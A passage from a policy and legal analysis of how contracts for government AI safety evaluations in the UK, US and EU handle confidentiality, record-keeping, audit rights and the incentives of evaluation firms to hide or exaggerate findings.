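An evaluator could easily meet this standard if it never publishes its transcripts and its contract promises confidentiality. It wouldn't have to prove that release would help a rival. Exemption 4 also has no public interest test, so an American requester can't argue for release on grounds of accountability, as a British one can. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold information, but courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under this exemption.

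The evaluator's position would be weaker if the agency had taken unlimited rights in the data, because a firm that has agreed to let the government publish its transcripts can hardly claim it provided them under an assurance of privacy. The exemption also doesn't cover CAISI's own analysis, because CAISI didn't obtain that from an outsider, though other exemptions, such as those for classified information and internal advice, might cover it.

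A request can also fail because the agency has no copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors sought the raw data from a government-funded study of diabetes treatments. The researchers owned and held the data, and the government had never used its right to obtain them. The Supreme Court ruled that the data weren't agency records, so the Freedom of Information Act didn't apply. If an American evaluator sends its agency a report but keeps the transcripts, the public may be unable to get the transcripts even though nobody has claimed an exemption. The British rule about information held on a department's behalf could lead to a different result.

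Some testing is done under a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or data but the government doesn't pay the partner. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose the partner's confidential commercial information. It also allows the laboratory to withhold results for up to five years, even those its own staff produced, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information if the partner had supplied them. After five years, the developer will probably have withdrawn the model.

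CAISI has signed an agreement of this kind with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers take the same form. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered research as well as testing, so those agreements could have taken this form. If they did, the five-year protection could cover much of what the government learned.

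### Forty-two requests about government algorithms

Better evidence on how contractors' secrecy affects public-records requests comes from an older field, state and local governments' use of predictive software. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 states to see whether the public could find out how governments used this software. They asked about six programs, in areas such as policing, bail and child protection, and sought the material an outsider would need to judge each one, including contracts, correspondence, details of the algorithm, and any studies of whether it worked.

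The public-records requests produced very little of the evidence. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about how the developers had built it. Some agencies didn't reply or had no relevant documents, and some courts answered that public-records law didn't apply to them. Contractors' secrecy also blocked some requests. For example, some courts that used a tool for assessing defendants before trial cited their agreements with the foundation that developed it.

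Brauneis and Goodman concluded that missing records were a bigger obstacle to disclosure than trade secrecy. Governments often hadn't recorded what they wanted from a program or how they had checked it, and hadn't insisted that contractors explain their work, so the documents people requested often didn't exist or the agency had never obtained them. Brauneis and Goodman also argued that agencies could be far more open without releasing source code.

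The study is a limited guide to AI evaluations. It covered state and local governments under many different laws, and it concerned software that made predictions about people, not tests of somebody else's model. Evaluations also involve security risks that bail software doesn't. But the missing records closely match the Gray Swan problem. If DSIT had accepted a report and never collected the transcripts, removing every confidentiality clause wouldn't have put the transcripts in its files.

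### How far each kind of audit can go

The table applies the British rules to the first Gray Swan contract and the American rules to a contract large enough to include the standard clause. The entries for transcripts and test items hold only if those materials still exist.

| Requester | Contract text | Price | Report | Transcripts | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's auditor | All | Full breakdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
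| National Audit Office | All | Full breakdown | Yes | Probably, with DSIT's help | Probably, with DSIT's help |
| Commons committee | All, if DSIT agrees | Total is public | If DSIT agrees | If DSIT agrees and can get them | If DSIT agrees and can get them |
| Public, UK | All except the specification and other redactions | Total | Perhaps in part | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| GAO | All | Total, and perhaps the costs | Yes | Probably | Probably |
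| Inspector general | All | Total, and perhaps the costs | Yes | Yes, by subpoena if necessary | Yes, by subpoena if necessary |
| Public, US | Probably with redactions | Usually the total | Perhaps in part | Very unlikely, and not if only the evaluator has them | Very unlikely |

Confidentiality barely limits a spending audit. Official auditors can see the whole contract, and even outsiders can learn something from the published notices. Contracts Finder (2024) shows that DSIT raised the value of its first Pattern Labs contract by exactly 50%. Its increase for Gryphon Scientific was about 47%. Under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, two of the main exceptions allowed a buyer to expand a contract by up to 50% without a new procurement. Both increases may have been lawful. The notices don't show which exception DSIT used, but an auditor could ask.

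Whether a process audit is possible depends much more on who wants to do it. Secrecy prevents the public from doing a proper one, because no outsider can check a grader without seeing the answers it graded. It doesn't stop DSIT's auditor, and it is only a small obstacle for the National Audit Office. Their audits depend mainly on whether the evaluator kept its files and whether anyone decides to look. According to DSIT's notice, Pattern Labs' safeguards team met one of the institute's researchers every week and delivered output steadily, so DSIT may already hold much of the record. If so, an auditor could start with DSIT's files without asking the firm for anything.

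No one in the table can audit a result using the evaluator's files alone, because repeating the test also requires the developer's model. Neither an audit clause nor a freedom-of-information request can make a British department produce a model it doesn't have. Developers can also choose who checks them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, but promised "wide-ranging access" to another organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

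## When a regulator relies on a contractor's findings

Anthropic could decline a British test because AISI has no power to insist on one. The European Commission has that power under the EU's AI Act. It can demand access to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of tasks, like the model behind ChatGPT), tell the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that breaks the rules. The Commission also pays contractors to build and run tests, so a private evaluator's result could become evidence in a case against the developer.

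If the Commission proposes to fine a developer because of a contractor's test, the developer has a right to see the file and answer it, and can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. Its lawyers have a stronger reason than any audit office to look for mistakes. By contrast, nothing in Gray Swan's contract with DSIT lets a developer see the evidence behind a mistaken report.

### What the AI Act allows

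| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 78 | Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. |
| 89 | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, monitors whether developers comply. Companies that build products on a model may complain about its developer. |
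| 92 | The Commission may evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and demand access to the model. |
| 93 | The Commission may ask a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. |
| 101 | The Commission may fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a request under Article 93. |

A fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission can ask for risk-reducing measures under Article 93 only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A contractor's poor test could therefore undermine those measures as well as a fine.

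The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, whereas DSIT had to keep SpecOpsInc's tasks away from models with logging. The drawback is that the developer then has no record of its own to compare with the evaluator's.

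The rules on independent experts are fairly demanding but don't automatically exclude an evaluator that works for developers. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, which is odd, because working for the Commission is little evidence of a firm's independence from OpenAI or Google.

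The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. The rules don't expressly require the Commission to tell the developer who the expert is, though the developer would struggle to object without knowing.

The Commission can appoint experts through an open call, through a procurement procedure, or directly from its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. Its call for panel members (European Commission, 2025) was stricter about commercial ties and excluded anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider.

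### The €9.08 million tender

In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme funded it, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The Commission's tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots that different bidders could win.

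Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm might happen and what level of capability should cause concern. It then builds new tests, adapts public ones, and writes a standard procedure and report template. The AI Office can also ask it to red-team models (try to defeat their safeguards), run human uplift studies, and give regular briefings on new models and incidents. The sixth lot covers the software and cloud support needed to test AI agents.

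The budgets in the table come from a procurement consultant's forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. They add up to the tender's full value.

| Lot | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Not known |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
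| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader not known |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

The names come from the winners' own announcements, because no official award notice for any lot appears to be readily available. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) that its consortium would work with the AI Office for three years. Its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, is working with the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford until the end of 2028.

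Some of these organisations also work for other governments. SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods for DSIT, and SecureBio (2026) described the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States. SecureBio plans to use existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones. The Commission benefits from the evaluators' experience, but agreement between two governments' findings would be less reassuring if the same firm had written both tests.

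The new tests must be "private to the Commission". The notice doesn't define "private", but the phrase must at least prevent a contractor from selling the same questions to developers, which DSIT's terms allowed Gray Swan to do. It's less clear whether the contractor may keep a copy of the questions, or whether the Commission could show them to an auditor or a developer's lawyers.

Under the tender, the same contractor helps the AI Office decide what counts as dangerous, builds a test for it and may then run that test on a model. A developer could object to this combination of roles, arguing that the contractor had defined the danger to suit its own test. The AI Office could answer that it makes the final decisions itself, but it would need records of the workshops to prove this.

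It is also unclear whether a winner of the tender automatically counts as an independent expert under the 2026 rules. Bids were due in August 2025, almost a year before the Commission adopted those rules. If Commission staff run a test that a contractor built, they may not need to appoint the contractor as an expert, and the independence checks might not apply. If the contractor runs the test on the Commission's behalf, the Commission would be wise to appoint it formally and obtain its declaration of interests first. Otherwise a developer could challenge the evaluation on procedural grounds, without finding any error in the scores.

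### What the contracts probably require

The winners' contracts don't appear to be public. The Commission normally starts from its model service contract and adapts it for each job. The model contract's usual terms are a reasonable guide to what FAR.AI and Technopolis agreed to, but their actual terms may differ.

Under the model contract, the EU owns the results and the intellectual property in them. The contractor keeps ownership of its earlier material, which it lists and licenses to the EU. For the biological tests, SecureBio would probably keep the rights in its Virology Capabilities Test, and the EU would own any new questions. The model contract defines a result as an intended outcome of the work, so if the contractor had to deliver only a report, it is unclear whether transcripts count as results. The Gray Swan contract leaves much the same doubt.

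The model contract's confidentiality rules deal with findings better than clause 14 of the Gray Swan contract, which didn't clearly require the contractor to keep its own findings secret. They cover information that either side receives from the other or has access to during the work, if one of them has identified it in writing as confidential. The Commission could therefore make a contractor keep its own findings secret, but somebody has to remember to identify them as confidential.

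Contractors must also avoid and report conflicts of interest. The model contract separately covers "professional conflicting interests", where a firm's other work could affect how well it does this job. An example would be an evaluator that sold safeguards to a developer and then tested them for the Commission. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, issued by the same department, required bidders to sign a declaration on both kinds of conflict. That tender was for chatbots that explain EU law, so a contract for testing AI models ought to require at least as much.

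Some versions of the model contract have capped a contractor's liability at three times the contract price, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. For a €1.8 million lot, that cap would be €5.4 million. DSIT's 125% cap would be €2.25 million and would apply even to some deliberate misconduct.

Official auditors have strong rights to see how a contractor spent its money. The model contract usually lets the Commission and the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), which investigates the misuse of EU funds, inspect a contractor's premises and files until five years after the final payment. The contractor must keep its original documents for the same period. The European Court of Auditors has similar rights, and the EU's treaties also let it inspect the premises of anyone in a member state who receives EU money. If FAR.AI keeps its records in California, where it is based, the contract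 may matter more than the treaties.

These bodies could support a spending audit and part of a process audit. OLAF might investigate whether a contractor had invented participants in an uplift study, and the Court of Auditors might examine whether the AI Office had used the tests it bought. Neither would normally decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### From a test to a judgment

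The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so no case could plausibly have gone from a test to a fine and a court judgment by October. It is unclear whether the Commission has begun an evaluation or opened proceedings, and it could start an evaluation without announcing it. The following case is invented.

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion releases a model in January 2027 and tells the AI Office that the model's safeguards stop 96% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The AI Office doubts this and appoints a contractor. The contractor sends the model 400 such requests and gets a usable answer to 124 (31%), compared with the roughly 16 implied by the developer's figure.

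The Commission can't fine the developer for scoring 31%, because the AI Act doesn't set a maximum. It has to connect the result to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and show that the developer broke that duty intentionally or negligently. It might argue that the developer tested its model carelessly or gave the AI Office misleading information. Either argument requires the contractor to have tested the model that the developer released, with its normal safeguards on, because a much higher score from a version with weakened safeguards would prove nothing about the 96%.

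In September the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer may now see the file, and has at least 21 days to send a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer's outside experts read the 124 answers and conclude that 60 contain code that wouldn't run. That leaves 64 usable answers, or 16%, so the developer's claim still looks wrong, but by much less.

If the contractor fixes its grader and scores the old transcripts again, the Commission would be wise to show the developer the new grader before relying on the new score in a decision. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, partly on the basis of a statistical model of prices. It had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but didn't show UPS the final one. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest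 court, upheld the ruling in 2019. UPS only had to show that it could have defended itself better, not that the Commission would have decided differently. The case concerned a merger rather than a fine, but a contractor's grader has much the same role as the price model did.

The maximum fine here would be €60 million. Suppose the Commission fines the developer €20 million and the developer challenges the fine in the General Court, normally within about two months. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In competition cases, judges check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, but they don't usually repeat the analysis. The court can appoint its own expert, though it rarely does, and the expert's work might come closer to a result audit.

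That review can still be rigorous. In 2022, the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel because it found errors in the Commission's analysis of whether Intel's rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024, 15 years after the Commission imposed the fine.

| Step | What must still exist |
|---|---|
| The contractor's test | The 400 requests, every answer, the grader, the settings, the exact model version and the contractor's declaration of interests |
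| Preliminary findings | All of this in the Commission's file, with an explanation of how it supports each allegation |
| The developer's reply | Readable transcripts and a working grader, and preferably the tested model |
| The fine | Both versions of the grader, both sets of scores, and the Commission's answer to each objection |
| The court case | The whole file, possibly for more than ten years |

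The procedural rules don't expressly require the developer to preserve the model version the contractor tested, so a retest might be impossible by September. The Commission could reduce this risk by setting conditions when it first demands access, or by obtaining a copy of the weights, though guarding the copy would be a serious burden.

The transcripts could also be lost. Article 78 requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, and the 2026 rules apply the same duty to independent experts. The rules also require experts to keep sensitive information available to the Commission, but a contractor could wrongly assume that it no longer needs the transcripts once it has delivered its report. It could then delete the only copy if the developer had switched off its logs and the Commission hadn't taken a copy of its own.

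The usual five-year period for keeping contract records may also be too short. If the contract in this case ends in early 2029 and the Commission makes its final payment then, the contractor must keep its records until early 2034. If the developer's conduct stopped in December 2027, the Commission normally has until December 2032 to impose a fine. But each investigative step, including a request for access to the model, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The deadline could therefore be as late as December 2037, or later if a court case suspends the period. The Commission therefore needs its own copy of the record, regardless of what the contractor must keep.

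The Commission might also act much earlier in a case like this. If it believes there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only to find that, at first sight, the developer has broken the rules. The AI Act generally gives the developer at least 10 working days to comment before such a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. The developer has no right to see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, which may come months later. A contractor's test might therefore do the most commercial damage before the developer's experts have read any of the transcripts.

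If the courts annulled the decision, the developer could ask the EU for compensation. It would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of the law and prove that the breach caused its losses. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion after winning its case over TNT, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022. The developer might likewise get the decision annulled and still bear the cost of the mistaken test.

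### Secret questions and the right to answer

The Commission wants its questions kept private so that it can use them again, but the developer needs to see them to find mistakes. The 2026 rules deal with this mainly by giving different people different versions of the file. The developer receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A small group of outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer may read the documents on the file without redactions. They must not share the contents with the developer, and the Commission can require them to read some documents at its offices.

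In the invented case, this arrangement would work fairly well for the 60 answers with broken code, because any competent programmer could find them. It would work less well if the mistake concerned the model, for example if the contractor had set it up in a way that disabled one of its safeguards. The developer's engineers might recognise this at once from a transcript, but the outside experts can't show it to them. The experts have one week to ask the Commission for a version they can pass on, and the Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, if the developer can't properly defend itself without it.

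Two exceptions could prevent even the outside experts from seeing the questions. The first lets the Commission withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if the harm to "the party that submitted" it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. This wording suits a rival company's trade secrets better than test questions. If the EU owns the questions, disclosure may do the contractor little harm, and the exception doesn't mention harm to the Commission's future testing.

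The second exception could be much wider. The right to see the file doesn't extend to "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission and several other bodies, including the scientific panel. The Commission could argue that its private tests are its own confidential information. The developer would answer that a test used to prove an offence is evidence, not an internal document, and that other rules entitle it to a redacted version of every document mentioned in the findings. The developer has the better argument, especially after the UPS judgment. If its experts couldn't see the questions, they couldn't even check that the test involved requests for help with cyberattacks.

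The Commission could avoid much of the problem by relying on, and disclosing, a random 200 of its 400 questions. If the success rate stayed at 31%, the margin of error would grow from about 4.5 percentage points to 6.4. Even the low end of that range, about 25%, is far above the 4% that the developer's claim implied, so the Commission could keep the other 200 questions for later tests without seriously weakening its case. This would be harder with a long practice attack on a simulated network, where there may be only a handful of tasks, each expensive to replace.

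The Commission can also require a contractor to identify the confidential parts of a document, justify each claim and supply a redacted copy. If the contractor doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the document as containing nothing confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the contractor has one week to object before disclosure, and the Commission can overrule the objection. An evaluator that wants to protect its earlier software should therefore keep it clearly separate from the material it creates for the Commission.

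### What the public can request

The public has much weaker rights than the developer. Under Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to EU documents, EU citizens and anyone who lives or has a registered office in a member state may ask the Commission for a document without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the General Court.

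The regulation covers only documents in an EU institution's possession. If the Commission accepted a contractor's report and never collected the transcripts, a requester probably couldn't get them, even if the EU owned them. British law might cover such files.

The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would harm public security, however strong the public's interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. Working attacks would probably fall under the first rule, and an evaluator's methods under the second.

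During an investigation, the Commission may be able to refuse a request for documents without reviewing each one. In a 2014 case involving the energy company EnBW, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that releasing papers from a cartel investigation would harm the companies and the investigation. The Commission would probably ask for the same presumption in AI Act cases, where companies also have to hand over secrets and may face fines.

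A case about medicines is more favorable to public access. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report over the objections of PTC Therapeutics, which had submitted it, because the company hadn't shown specifically enough how releasing each part would harm it. A requester could argue that an AI evaluation report is closer to a clinical study report than to a cartel file, particularly once the case is over and the developer has withdrawn the model. The argument would be strongest for scores, numbers of attempts and descriptions of the method, and very weak for the questions themselves.

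## How holding the evidence changes the evaluator's incentives

If an evaluator keeps the only transcripts, the buyer can read its report but can't see how carefully it did the work. The evaluator can then save money by taking less care than the buyer paid for, which economists call moral hazard. Builders have the same temptation, but a bad roof eventually leaks. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability may cause no visible trouble for years, and the evaluator holds the best evidence of the mistake.

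### When it pays to admit a mistake

Suppose an evaluator discovers, after delivering its report, that its grader was wrong. The Gray Swan contract would probably oblige it to tell DSIT, but DSIT may have no other way of finding out. An evaluator that cared only about money would compare two costs. Admitting the mistake costs R, which covers rerunning the affected tests and compensating DSIT for the delay. Staying silent costs L if somebody discovers the mistake, which happens with probability p. The evaluator admits the mistake only if:

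R < p × L

The Gray Swan terms cap damages at 125% of the price, which is £625,000 on a £500,000 contract. If R, the cost of repeating the work, is £150,000 and p, the chance of discovery, is 10%, staying silent about a mistake costs the evaluator £62,500 on average. An evaluator worried only about damages would therefore say nothing. It would admit the mistake only if the chance of discovery were above 24%, or above 80% if it had to repeat the whole test. A bigger contract wouldn't help, because the cap and the cost of repeating the work both rise with the price.

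Reputation raises L. Suppose the evaluator expects to earn £600,000 in profit from future work for DSIT and £900,000 from other customers.

| What the evaluator loses if somebody discovers the hidden mistake | L | It admits the mistake if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Damages up to the cap | £625,000 | 24% |
| Damages and DSIT's future business | £1,225,000 | 12% |
| Damages and all its future business | £2,125,000 | 7% |

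If the evaluator stands to lose all its business and has a 10% chance of being found out, hiding the mistake costs it £212,500 on average, which is more than admitting it would cost.

Secrecy lowers p because fewer people read the evidence. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten readers will notice it. Secrecy can also lower L. If DSIT discovers the mistake and tells nobody, the evaluator keeps its other customers (the second row of the table instead of the third).

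Extra reviewers help less if they share a blind spot, which is a particular danger when the reviewers are AI systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a formula from reliability engineering. If a shared weakness hides a fault from every reviewer with probability s, and each reviewer otherwise misses it with probability q, then k reviewers all miss it with probability s + (1 − s)q^k. Adding reviewers never brings this below s. If s is 50% and q is 90%, ten reviewers find the fault only 33% of the time. These figures are assumptions, and the paper's percentages also come from chosen values, not measured audits. But they suggest that DSIT would gain little by checking transcripts with the same AI model that the evaluator used to grade them.

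The buyer's reaction to an honest admission matters as much as the chance of discovery. If customers were as likely to abandon an evaluator that confessed as one they had caught, R would rise to £1.65 million and the evaluator would stay silent unless p exceeded 78%. DSIT's contract with Gray Swan doesn't promise any leniency, and DSIT can end it over a material breach even if the firm has already reported and fixed the breach.

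Hiding a known mistake might count as fraud, and the cap doesn't apply to fraud. That raises L only if DSIT's own losses exceed the cap, and DSIT would have to prove that the evaluator knew about the mistake, probably from the evaluator's own messages. The calculation also leaves out honesty. Many people who test AI models do so because they worry about the risks, and they would report a mistake even if doing so hurt their employer, but a buyer that never checks has to rely on that honesty.

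### Too little checking

The same potential losses affect whether an evaluator looks for mistakes at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its report contains the £150,000 mistake, and all its future business is at stake. Not looking costs it an average of £42,500 (20% of £212,500). Looking, and admitting the mistake if it finds it, costs an average of £30,000 (20% of £150,000) plus the cost of the search. The evaluator should therefore spend at most £12,500 on the search, or 2.5% of the contract price. If only damages were at stake, it would hide any mistake it found, so it would have no financial reason to look.

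The Gray Swan contract leaves much of the decision about how to check the work to the firm. Under clause 3.1.1.4, the firm applies its own quality checks unless these conflict with the contract. Its invoices must list what it delivered, but the standard terms don't require them to show how long anyone spent checking it. Late delivery, however, is a default that DSIT can see at once. The first contract lasted only eight weeks, and a team running late could have skipped a second reading of the transcripts without changing how the report looked. The withheld specification may have required more, such as having two people separately grade a sample of transcripts.

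Outsiders have difficulty showing that an evaluator has done too little checking. When a shared test environment run by the evaluator Irregular failed in 2026, the failure proved that serious faults can get through, but not that anybody had skimped on checks to save money. An investigator would need timesheets and internal messages to show that.

### Selective reporting

An evaluator can also mislead its buyer without inventing anything, by choosing which results to report. Suppose a model's true success rate at an attack is 10%, and the evaluator runs five equally hard versions of the test, with ten attempts at each. There is an 88% chance that the model fails every attempt in at least one version, which would let the evaluator make it look harmless. There is also a 31% chance that the model succeeds three or more times in at least one version, which would let the evaluator report a success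 rate at least three times the true one. If the evaluator had run only one version, that chance would be 7%.

A tester can have honest reasons for leaving out results. The software may have crashed, or the tester may have dropped a version after finding a fault in it. But the buyer can't judge the reasons for leaving out a version it has never heard of.

Even proof that nobody tampered with the transcripts wouldn't solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish between who could have altered a record and what the record covers. They cite a company that monitored public web addresses and found 74 readings that stopped at exactly its software's size limit. Those readings could have passed every test for tampering and still been incomplete. Similarly, DSIT could confirm that every transcript it received was genuine and never learn about four other versions of the test.

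Gray Swan must keep full records on everything to do with the contract. These should include results it didn't report, so an auditor could ask for them. The standard terms don't require the firm to list those results in its report, although a skilled evaluator might be expected to do so. Readers of published assessments may not learn about unreported results either. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings about a developer.

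### Private tests that are hard to replace

An evaluator that keeps its own tests becomes harder to replace with each contract. A new firm could write new tests, but DSIT couldn't fairly compare the scores with earlier ones. If the new scores were higher, the models might have become more dangerous or the tests might be easier. The old evaluator therefore has less reason to fear losing DSIT's business. If DSIT would keep buying from it after discovering a hidden mistake, and wouldn't tell anybody else, the first row of the table applies again.

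The Gray Swan contract deals with this only in part. Clause 10.5.1.6 requires the firm to help a replacement supplier free of charge and to co-operate fully in the handover, but only when a contract ends early. If the work finishes on the planned date, DSIT still has a permanent licence to use the firm's earlier software, but the licence is of little use without a copy.

DSIT has hired Gray Swan at least twice and Pattern Labs three times, and it described Gray Swan's second job as building on existing work. DSIT may depend on these firms, or it may just be satisfied with their work. It received 18 tenders for its cyber and autonomy contract in July 2025, so it probably had plenty of alternatives by then, at least for that kind of work.

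### Paid work for developers

An evaluator that sells services to a developer may not want to give the government a damaging report on that developer's model, because it could lose a customer that may well be worth more to it than DSIT is.

Some of these ties are public. Gray Swan, for example, advertises its work for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its co-founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, during Gray Swan's second contract with DSIT. This doesn't show that either relationship affected a test. The published contract can't show how DSIT handled the appointment, because work under that contract had ended months earlier.

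Confidentiality clauses can hide financial ties between evaluators and developers that people would want to know about. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. This wasn't a government contract, and the arrangement doesn't prove that any score was wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits.

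Clause 32 of the Gray Swan contract requires the firm to make sure that neither it nor its staff have an "actual, potential or perceived" conflict of interest, and to tell DSIT promptly if one arises or is likely to. DSIT then considers whether any measures could resolve the conflict, and may end the contract immediately if none could resolve an actual or potential one. A conflict that is only perceived must be reported but isn't a ground for termination under this clause.

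The contract's definition of a conflict of interest is narrower than these duties suggest. It covers conflicts between the "financial or personal duties" of the supplier or its staff and the duties they owe DSIT. A promise to keep a developer's secrets is clearly a duty, but the hope of winning that developer's next contract is an interest and not obviously a duty, even though it may influence a report more. Because the definition depends on DSIT's reasonable opinion, DSIT could still treat that hope as a conflict, but it could also decide that a firm with several developers as customers has no conflict.

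Gray Swan's contract doesn't ban it from working for developers, require a gap between jobs, or make it list its customers and what they pay. The European Commission does have to consider an expert's contracts with developers over the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require evaluators to disclose all such financial relationships.

Gray Swan must appoint a compliance officer, whose responsibilities include the conflict rules, but that person works for the firm. DSIT may also end the contract if somebody takes control of the firm without DSIT's approval, for example if a developer buys it during a test. After the contract ended, a developer could buy the firm and its files without asking DSIT. The duty of confidence would still apply, but the people bound by it would then work for the company they had tested.

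### Exaggerated risk

An evaluator may also gain from making a model look more dangerous than it is. An alarming result gives the government a reason to buy more tests, and a series of reassuring results might lead a minister to ask why the government is still paying for testing.

Damages do little to prevent this. In the earlier false-alarm example, the developer lost £20 million but DSIT lost only £150,000. If admitting the mistake also costs the evaluator £150,000, it saves nothing by confessing, even if discovery is certain. Only its reputation gives it a financial reason to correct the report.

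A developer that sees a falsely alarming report about its model has the motive, the staff and the model access to disprove it. An evaluator is therefore probably more likely to get away with exaggeration in a general claim, such as one about what AI agents will soon be able to do, than in a finding about a particular company's model. No company has a similar motive to challenge a report that is too reassuring.

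Evaluators have an interest in recommending more testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of leading developers when they buy AI. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and other organisations that might carry out such audits, which the paper discloses by listing each author's employer. This interest isn't evidence of exaggeration, since people who believe a risk is serious would naturally both study it and call for more study. But a buyer that gets all its advice on how much testing it needs from people who sell tests should want a second opinion.

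### The buyer's own reasons for secrecy

The buyer doesn't always want to find the evaluator's mistakes. By the time somebody discovers that a report was wrong, DSIT may have given its findings to ministers or used them in talks with a developer. Correcting the report would show that officials had paid for poor work and failed to notice, and they can probably avoid having to explain this if they never look for mistakes. An audit also takes staff time and might annoy a developer whose co-operation the AI Security Institute needs.

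Under clause 10.4.1.5, DSIT may end the contract immediately if Gray Swan or a related company embarrasses the department, damages its reputation or reduces public trust in it. This applies even if the supplier hasn't broken the contract or said anything untrue. Suppose Gray Swan told DSIT in confidence that its grader had been wrong, and a minister then had to correct a statement to Parliament. The firm would have embarrassed the department by doing what the contract required. It could reasonably argue that a supplier can't lose its contract for making a compulsory report, but the clause contains no such exception. DSIT can also make the firm drop a subcontractor on the same grounds.

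A supplier that embarrasses DSIT may end up worse off than one with a conflict of interest. If DSIT ends the contract because the supplier embarrassed it, the supplier must pay the reasonable cost of a replacement, up to the cap. If DSIT ends it over an unresolved conflict, the supplier must pay that cost only if DSIT can also rely on a breach. DSIT could end the contract without giving a reason, but only with 90 days' notice, which is longer than the first Gray Swan contract lasted.

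The embarrassment clause is a standard government contract term, not one written to silence AI evaluators. DSIT also has good reasons to want the truth. The institute employs researchers who care whether a result is right, and it would lose more credibility if an outsider found a mistake first. Still, the clause raises R in the evaluator's calculation, because the evaluator could lose the contract by admitting a mistake.

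### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

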